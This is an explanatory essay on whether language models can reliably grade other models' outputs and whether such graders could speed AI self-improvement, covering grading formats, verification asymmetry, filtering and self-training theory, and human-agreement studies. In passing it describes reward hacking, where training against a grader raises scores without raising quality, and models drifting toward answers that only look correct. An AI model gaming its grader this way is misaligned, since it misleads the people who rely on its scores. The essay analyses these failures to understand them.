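# Can language models accurately grade other language models, and what would that mean for the speed of AI improvement?

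## What it means for one model to grade another

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write text in reply to text. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write code, and increasingly to assess such work when other language models produce it. A language model that assesses another model's work is a grader. Much of the literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave that name to using a strong model in place of human raters.

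The accuracy of the grades matters because researchers and companies quote them as measurements. It also matters because developers use the grades to build new models, so a grader good enough to replace human reviewers might change how fast AI improves.

Mechanically there isn't much to it. Someone writes a prompt containing a task, an answer and some instructions about what counts as good, and the grader returns a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. A prompt in that style might run:

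> Rate the answer below from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. Give your reasons first, then the score. The question was "Why does ice float on water?" The answer was "Because ice is colder than water, and cold things rise."

A competent grader would reply that the answer is clear but names the wrong cause, and that ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. It would end with something like "Score: 2", and a few lines of code would then extract the number. Anyone who wants to check the score can read the reasons in the reply.

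That prompt scores a single answer. Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, two answers to the same question and asked it to pick the better one or declare a tie. In one case, two chatbots had to give three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. The first repeated a phrase about the money supply three times, while the second wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 chose the second answer, citing the repetition and missing examples in the first.

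Comparing answers side by side can reveal differences too small to show up in separate scores. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 10 answers make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warned that the scores may shift when a different model does the grading.

Either format can include a reference answer, a solution known to be correct, so that the grader only has to compare answers instead of working out the solution itself. On a small set of math questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misgraded when given the problem alone, but the wrong answers in the grading prompt misled it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025)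 reports that a reference also makes grades less variable and discourages a preference for long-winded answers.

Plenty of tasks have no single correct answer to serve as a reference, and there a rubric can help. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader applies to an output. In the form that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the grader gives a yes or no on each criterion, and every task can have its own list. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting score as a weighted sum:

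$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the answer, $c_k$ the $k$-th criterion, $s$ the grader's score on that criterion and $w_k$ its weight. Suppose the rubric for the ice question gives 3 points for naming density as the cause, 1 for mentioning that water expands as it freezes and 1 for plain language. The answer about cold things rising gets 1 point out of 5, and "Ice is less dense than water" gets 4. The rubric makes the grader's task easier, but it shifts some of the judgment to whoever wrote the rubric, and an answer gets no credit for strengths the rubric omits.

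### Prompted models, reward models and test programs

In all of these examples the grader is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. A reward model is a language model that its developers have modified and trained to output only a number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built one to score helpfulness. The company had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers four times each with the order shuffled, then averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained the reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs to give the winners higher numbers. The reward model therefore learned from a prompted grader's verdicts, and could have learned that grader's mistakes too.

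For math and programming, DeepSeek used a program instead of either kind of model. The program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against a set of test cases. This requires no judgment at the moment of grading, because whoever wrote the tests supplied it beforehand. Tasks whose results a program can check this way are called verifiable. They include formal proofs, which proof-checking software can confirm line by line. Open-ended tasks have no mechanical check, so the quality of a result is a matter of judgment.

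*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes program checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle. In one test, a Claude model had to book a flight under an airline's rules. It found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test marked it as a failure. So even on a verifiable task, the program's verdict can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct verdict known independently of the grader.

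Much real work needs both tests and judgment to grade. Suppose a developer fixes a login system that accepted empty passwords. Tests can establish that an empty password no longer works, but a person or a grader with a rubric has to judge whether the new code is readable. A research report is more open-ended. Experts may disagree about whether it is comprehensive, and Anthropic advises developers to frequently compare a grader's verdicts on such work with expert judgment.

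### What the grades are for

The oldest use of grades is to measure a model by running it on a fixed set of tasks, averaging the grades, and comparing the result with another model's. The second use is to select among outputs. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers and the system keeps the one the grader scores highest, which improves what the user sees without changing the model. The third use is training, which changes the model based on the grades.

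Different errors matter for each of these uses. Random mistakes largely average out over a thousand test questions, but a consistent bias towards one model's style does not. A grader that ranks models correctly overall may still be useless for selection if it cannot tell which of five answers to the same question is best. Training shifts the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake.

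Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on grades. The model writes several answers to a question, and each answer receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, and repeats the process with new questions. DeepSeek's version produced 16 answers per question and scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The reward is the only information about an answer's quality that the procedure uses.

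This worked very well when programs supplied the rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the project's first model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a 2024 high-school math competition over the course of training. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies the method to long research answers, which no program can check. A grader gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a rubric, and training raises the expected score.

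People could in principle supply all these grades, and researchers still test graders of quality against human judgment, but human grading takes a lot of labor. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts in each occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had made it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, one expert would need more than five working weeks to make one comparison for each of the 220 tasks in the public set, and the work would have to be repeated for the next model. Selection is harder in one respect, because someone must read all n answers while the user waits for one.

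Human grading is impractical for training at this scale. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers to grade. At one minute per grade, people would have needed about 89,000 hours, or roughly 44 years of full-time work. At the pace of the *GDPval* experts, they would have needed more than 2,600 years.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the spread of AI graders to this cost. It also notes that researchers rarely scrutinize the graders' judgments beyond comparing them with human labels. Some developers now have another model grade the grader's verdicts, which may catch errors but leaves open how anyone knows that model is right.

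### The argument about speed

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as Claude came to write most of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. They connect this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a piece of work takes eight hours to write and two to check, instant writing makes the job only five times faster, and any further gain has to come from faster checking.

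This is where graders enter the debate about how fast AI will improve. The argument that good graders would speed things up has four premises:

1. Models produce more work than people can check.
2. AI graders are accurate enough to replace that checking.
3. Selecting outputs by AI grades, or training on them, makes better models.
4. Better models are better graders.

If all four hold, the grader helps make a better model, which becomes the next grader, and human reviewers no longer determine how fast models improve.

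Of the four claims, the one about volume is the easiest to accept. The claim about accuracy has to be tested, and the results could easily differ between a math problem and a research proposal. Researchers usually do this by comparing AI grades with human ones, sometimes using a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

The third premise does not follow from the second. A grader may be reliable on the answers models ordinarily write but unreliable on the unusual ones that training against it produces. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality of the answers does not. Better models are plausibly better graders, but GPT-4 misgraded a problem it could solve, which suggests that skill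 at solving problems does not guarantee skill at grading them.

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that progress will accelerate, because the premises don't specify the size of any improvement. If the first turn of the loop improves a model by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on forever, each model is better than the last and is also a better grader, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. For progress to keep speeding up, each turn must improve the model enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

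*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even though human labor, computing power and other outside inputs have stopped growing. In the paper's models, this depends on whether the combined strength of the feedback passes a threshold.

The general form of the argument is older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

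Good needed no separate premise about grading because judging a design is an intellectual activity, so his machine is by definition superb at it. Today's systems come with no such guarantee, so the accuracy of graders has to be argued for separately. Good's word "unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces the passage.

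Later writers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, made "recursive self-improvement" the common name for the process Good had in mind, but people now use the term to mean different things. Two of the economists behind the 2026 paper sorted these meanings in a note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others use it only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says nobody has achieved. Clark has also distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*,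 instead distinguishes AI systems that work as researchers and build other, better AI systems from a single system that rewrites its own design.

Whether a good grader would amount to recursive self-improvement depends on how that term is defined. Under the loosest definition, a company that trains a model on another model's grades is already doing it. Under the strictest, even a perfect grader would fall short, since people might still choose which problems to work on. The definition best suited to the question of speed lies between these two, with AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which in turn help more, by an amount that has to be measured. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists the evaluator, or grader, as one of four things a system can improve, alongside its behavior in use, the model that training produces and the research process itself.

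## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

Anyone who claims that training on AI grades makes better models has to explain how a model could recognize a right answer it failed to write. The grader may be the same model as the student, or one no more able. The usual explanation is that checking an answer can take far less work than producing one. Filling in a sudoku means trying many digits against many constraints, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeats. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example, the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

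In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compared how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly tell whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. People can make a task easy to check by first writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, as DeepSeek did for math and code.

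Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is ideal for this when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only marked pass or fail. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

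### Where checking is as hard as doing

A similar selection effect may explain why the general claim sounds so plausible. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for some of the problems that are easy to check, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of other problems.

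For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

One reply is that whoever assigns the work can reject anything that is hard to check. A manager who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. This works well unless something pushes the author towards programs that look correct but aren't. Training against a grader may do this, since it rewards whatever passes. The reply is stronger when a second model helps with the checking. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once the second model demonstrates an attack, confirming it is easy.

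A more ordinary difficulty is finding a subtle flaw in a long argument. To accept a 50-step argument, a grader has to be right about every step. If it judged each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 50 right only about 61% of the time. Some claims can't be settled by reading. Like the diet, a proposed new way to train models has to be tested in an experiment.

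### The generation-verification gap

So the useful question is how much a given model gains from checking on a given kind of task. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this an exact form. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from model $f$. A grader $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ converts that score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so low-scoring answers drop out. The filtered model then gives answers with probability

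$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement that filtering brings:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

If 40% of a model's answers to a question are right before filtering and 55% after, the gap is 15 points. The gap is positive whenever filtering tends to give more weight to better answers. Despite its name, it is not the difference between a test score for solving and one for checking.

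A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible there. Going from 40% to 55% is a relative gap of 25%, because the model gains 15 of the 60 points available.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from three families of openly available models, Qwen, Llama and Yi, and had the models grade them. On two sets of math problems, nearly every grading method gave the smallest models no gain, even though they could solve some of the problems. With certain methods, such as asking for reasons and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a large body of text. They conjecture that the relative gap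 rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computing power, which would mean that each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The kind of task mattered as much as size. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model, which has 72 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, was right 41% of the time, and grading its own answers added less than one percentage point. Presumably a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. On 4-by-4 sudokus, grading raised the same model's score from 9% to 26%, by far the largest of these gains, while versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. The smaller models' results don't fit the simple intuition that checking is easier than solving, since sudoku is a standard example of a problem whose answers are easy to check. The check may be easy for a short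 computer program, but a language model has to be able to carry it out to benefit from it.

Song and colleagues also paired different models as answerer and grader. The gap grew when they used a larger grader with the same answerer. It shrank when they used a larger answerer with the same grader, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A lab that keeps last year's grader while its models improve should therefore expect the grader to help less and less.

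These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and the trivia result has since needed qualification. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps between checking and producing an answer from computational ones, such as sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a model may recognize good prose that it can't write. To study factual gaps, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. Every model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. The same order appeared in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, which were tested on closing stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers since 2002. The models could neither confirm nor produce facts about poorly covered events, could only confirm them for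 events with somewhat better coverage, and could do both for well-covered events.

The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave models the answers to confirm, while Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. A model that recognizes the right cure but never names it has no correct answer to select. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on changed facts, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to check facts.

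### How much filtering helps

Whether filtering is worth doing depends mostly on how many wrong answers the grader lets through. In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers, of which 20 are right. A lenient grader passes 96% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, leaving about 19 right answers and 60 wrong ones. About 24% of the remaining answers are right, only slightly more than the original 20%. A strict grader passes the same share of right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, leaving about 19 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 71% are right.

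In general, let $p$ be the share of answers that are right to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Let $t$ be the true acceptance rate, the share of right answers that the grader passes, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. (From here on $f$ is this rate and no longer a model.) The share of right answers in the surviving pool is

$$p'=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

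and subtracting $p$ gives the generation-verification gap for this kind of filter:

$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Filtering helps exactly when $t$ exceeds $f$. With the 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 4. Filtering multiplies those odds by $t/f$, which is 1.28 for the lenient grader and 9.6 for the strict one.

The base rate matters too. If only 2 of the 100 answers were right, the strict grader would pass about 2 right answers and 10 wrong ones, leaving a pool 16% right. When successes are rare, as with research ideas that work, a grader has to reject nearly all the failures before its approval means much. If a second reading's errors were independent of the first's, requiring the strict grader to pass an answer twice would raise the share of right answers from the original 20% to about 96%. Real gains are smaller. For the largest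 Qwen-2 model, Song and colleagues gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three grading methods, and 3.7 points from keeping only answers that passed all three.

A grader that gives numerical scores has no single pair of rates, because $t$ and $f$ both fall as the passing mark rises. Plotting $t$ against $f$ gives the grader's ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that this curve determines the accuracy of both threshold filtering and best-of-n selection. It also shows that results from a few samples generally can't predict results from many. When a grader picks the best of 1,000 answers, accuracy depends on the very top of its scale, where a few wrong answers with very high scores can cause most of the errors. A trial with five answers would rarely include one of them. The theory doesn't give the actual rates, which can only be measured by testing the grader on answers with known errors.

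### Training on the model's own best answers

To change the model itself, developers can train it to imitate the answers that passed the filter. If it imitates them well, its accuracy rises by about the generation-verification gap, minus any accuracy lost in training.

It is puzzling that a model can improve by training on answers it graded itself, because everything in the training data came from the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain as sharpening, in which training moves probability onto answers that the model could already produce and that its own scoring prefers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives each of 14 different wrong answers 5% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its accuracy on that question from 30% to 100%. If it gave one wrong answer 40%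 of the time instead, the same training would reduce its accuracy to zero.

For their proofs Huang and colleagues use a very simple self-grade, the probability that the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ assigns to a whole answer. Computing this for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer that has the highest value can be intractable, so here too checking is cheaper than producing. Write $y^*(x)$ for that most likely answer to question $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ counts as sharpened, to within tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if

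$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

In words, it gives the old model's favorite answer almost always, on almost all questions. The cost depends on how often that answer turned up in the first place, which the coverage coefficient measures:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the favorite has a probability of 1 in 20 on every question, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 20, and it takes about 20 draws to see the favorite once. Huang and colleagues prove that for some classes of models, any method that only draws samples and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. The simple method of training on the best of n samples comes close to that minimum. At worst, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous for long texts.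 Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit if the class of models has helpful structure.

The theorems cover how to reach the answer a model grades highest, but only experiments can show whether that answer is good. Across seven models and six tasks, using this crude self-grade to choose among 50 samples per question often beat the standard method of taking the most likely next word at each step. Training on the chosen answers preserved a good part of the benefit in the models Huang and colleagues tried.

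### Why the gains should level off

If a trained model can grade its new answers and train again, the process might go on indefinitely. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose equations under which it doesn't. Their model tracks two quantities over training time $t$ (no longer the acceptance rate). The solver uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer, and the verifier uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average for answers that the model has picked from several of its own. Lower is better for both. The difference between them drives the improvement:

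$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k(U_s-U_v)-b$$

The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast solving and verifying improve, while $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives them. Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so solving catches up with verifying. The gap shrinks, progress slows, and the solver approaches a plateau exponentially:

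$$U_s(t)\approx U_{s,\infty}+\frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},\qquad U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

where $\delta=U_{s,0}-U_{v,0}-b/k$ is the part of the initial gap that training can use up. Take a solver that starts at 1.0 and a verifier at 0.6, with $b=0$ and $\beta$ a quarter of $\alpha$. Both end at about 0.47. The solver finishes ahead of where the verifier began, because the verifier improved along the way, and a larger initial gap would have carried it further.

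The equations fit well. Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on its own selected answers for ten rounds. Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in its uncertainty. The model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on harder math and from 73% to 89% on easier math. Song and colleagues also saw the gap nearly disappear within two or three rounds. But many other curves that level off would fit ten data points about as well, and a model that trains on its own answers tends to become more certain whether or not those answers are right.

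A more basic reservation is that the plateau follows from assuming $\alpha>\beta$, meaning that answering improves faster than grading. If both improved at the same rate, the gap between them would never close, and the equations would predict steady progress until uncertainty neared zero and they stopped making sense. So in this model, a loop can avoid leveling off, but only if better models are better graders by enough that grading improves as fast as answering.

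Adding answers from an outside model raised the plateau only when that model was clearly better. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers the small models had selected themselves with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On the harder problems, this raised scores 1 to 3 points above self-training alone. On the easier ones, where DeepSeek-V3 was 91% accurate and the small models had already reached 89%, it made no difference or did slight harm. Whether the outside answers were added early or late mattered little.

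### Whether a closed loop can learn anything

There is an argument from information theory that none of this can lead far. A theorem called the data-processing inequality holds that processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. If $X$ is the world, $Y$ a model's training data and $Z$ anything that someone computes from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that trains on its own output, under its own grades, is computing from what it already has. Its successor therefore can't contain more information about the world than it does.

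*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) builds on this to argue that the "Singularity", meaning runaway self-improvement, is not near for purely statistical language models. If a successor trains only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training yields the same model again. Imperfect training yields a different model, but nothing ensures that it is better, and rare cases may disappear over many rounds. Adding grades doesn't necessarily help, because when one family of models both writes and grades the answers, rising scores may only mean that the models agree with each other more.

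Huang and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it settles the matter. They argue that training on self-graded answers makes existing information usable without creating any. Cook's number, the product of two primes, illustrates the difference. It completely determines both primes, so in the theorem's sense it contains all the information about them, yet nobody can recover them. A computer that found them after running for a million years would have added no information. The same is true of mathematics in general, since axioms determine which theorems follow from them. A closed loop with enough computing power and a sound proof checker could keep finding theorems without violating the inequality.

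Zenil and colleagues concede this point, writing that different search procedures can make different parts of the same information accessible to a learner with limited resources. Their thesis, that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator", is narrower than their title. Filtering by grades is not pure distribution matching, because it changes what the successor imitates. Whether that change is an improvement again depends on whether $t$ exceeds $f$.

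They also allow that proof checkers, experiments and measurements can correct a loop from outside, and that surprisingly little correction may be enough. In their simple model, outside data have weight $\alpha_s$ in round $s$ (not the $\alpha$ of the equations above), and the share of the original error left after $T$ rounds is

$$\beta_T=\prod_{s=1}^{T}(1-\alpha_s)$$

If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, even though the share approaches zero. If it shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58% of the error never goes away.

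The objection is still strong for facts about the world that can't be learned by thinking alone. A loop without outside contact might produce a new theorem, but it can't establish whether the bison diet works. In practice, few loops have run without such contact for long. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and find that most level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated rely on external benchmarks and human-written criteria.

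### How many human labels a grader can save

For open-ended work, the outside check is usually a person, so a grader that greatly reduced the number of human verdicts needed would be nearly as good as one that replaced them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how much a grader can reduce that number when the aim is to estimate the share $p$ of a model's answers that are right.

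A model's estimated score can be badly wrong if it relies on the grades alone. With acceptance rates $t$ and $f$ as in the filtering formula, the estimated score is $pt+(1-p)f$. The lenient grader from the example would give a score of 79% to a model that is right 20% of the time. High raw agreement doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. A grader that gives the correct verdict on a fraction $r$ of the answers can still misstate a model's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, so a ranking is safe only for models whose scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement, that gap is 30 points, while the best models often differ by two or three.

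A grader can even rank models in reverse order of ability. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets right every question the grader would, plus some the grader would get wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. A milder version of this happened with real models. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the order of the top ten models changed drastically, even though Llama 3 70B scores 79% on the exam.

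The remedy is to have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the grader. If the grader scores $N$ answers, and both a person and the grader score another $n$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

where $s$ is the human verdict and $\tilde s$ the grader's. The first term is the grader's average and the second subtracts its bias. A refined version also adjusts how much to rely on the grader. With unlimited free grades, it makes each human label worth

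$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Then $\tau$ is at most 2, and the grader saves at most half of the human labels, however many grades it produces.

If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes every answer will agree with people on 90% of them but save no human labels. The most useful grader with the same agreement rate never passes a wrong answer and rejects one in nine of the right ones. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so 556 human labels with the grader would be as useful as 1,000 without it. In experiments on MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues saved more than half the labels only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

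The bound applies to measuring average scores. It doesn't limit selection or training, where a grader can help as long as it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. It also doesn't apply when the grader's verdicts are right more often than the model's answers, which may well be the case on tasks where checking is easier than solving. But a company testing its newest model on open-ended work often has no grader that accurate, and then a grader can at most halve the number of labels the company needs.

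## How closely AI grades match human ratings

Researchers usually test a grader on open-ended work by running an agreement study, in which people and the grader separately rate the same outputs. The share of ratings that match is called the raw agreement.

A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made AI graders popular. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers, and had GPT-4 compare the same pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

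A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Suppose each rater independently gives the more popular verdict 89% of the time. Two raters then agree about 81% of the time, but a grader that always gives the popular verdict matches any one rater 89% of the time. That is the highest agreement any grader could reach with raters who agree with each other 81% of the time, and the limit is lower if the raters are nearly unanimous on some questions and evenly split on others. GPT-4 was therefore close to the highest possible agreement with these raters, so a better grader could not have scored much higher.

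The 85% also excludes about a third of the comparisons, in which the person or GPT-4 declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement was nearly 100% when one chatbot was far better than the other and about 70% when they were close, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of a model.

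When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanations. The raters found the explanations sensible in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The explanations may have included things the raters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who choose between two answers by flipping coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

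$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

When two verdicts are equally common, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5, so 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes every answer gets a kappa of 0, because the observed agreement, $p_o$, and $p_e$ are both 0.9.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study to use kappa on AI graders. In March and April 2026, the researchers collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders from nine developers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human raters ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511. Kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement for every grader, which the researchers attribute to the correction for chance.

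The correction for chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The best grader on MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Correcting 84.9% for chance gives a kappa of 0.70 if there are two equally common verdicts and 0.77 if there are three. The rest of the gap almost certainly comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the human rater called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. On that estimate, roughly half of the gap comes from counting ties and half from correcting for chance. The other two benchmarks have no ties in their reference verdicts, and most of their gaps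 are close to what the correction for chance predicts.

By the same arithmetic, the 63% agreement between human raters on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 10 of the 21 graders did at least that well. The low kappas are therefore less alarming, because a kappa near 0.5 is about the level of agreement between people on this benchmark.

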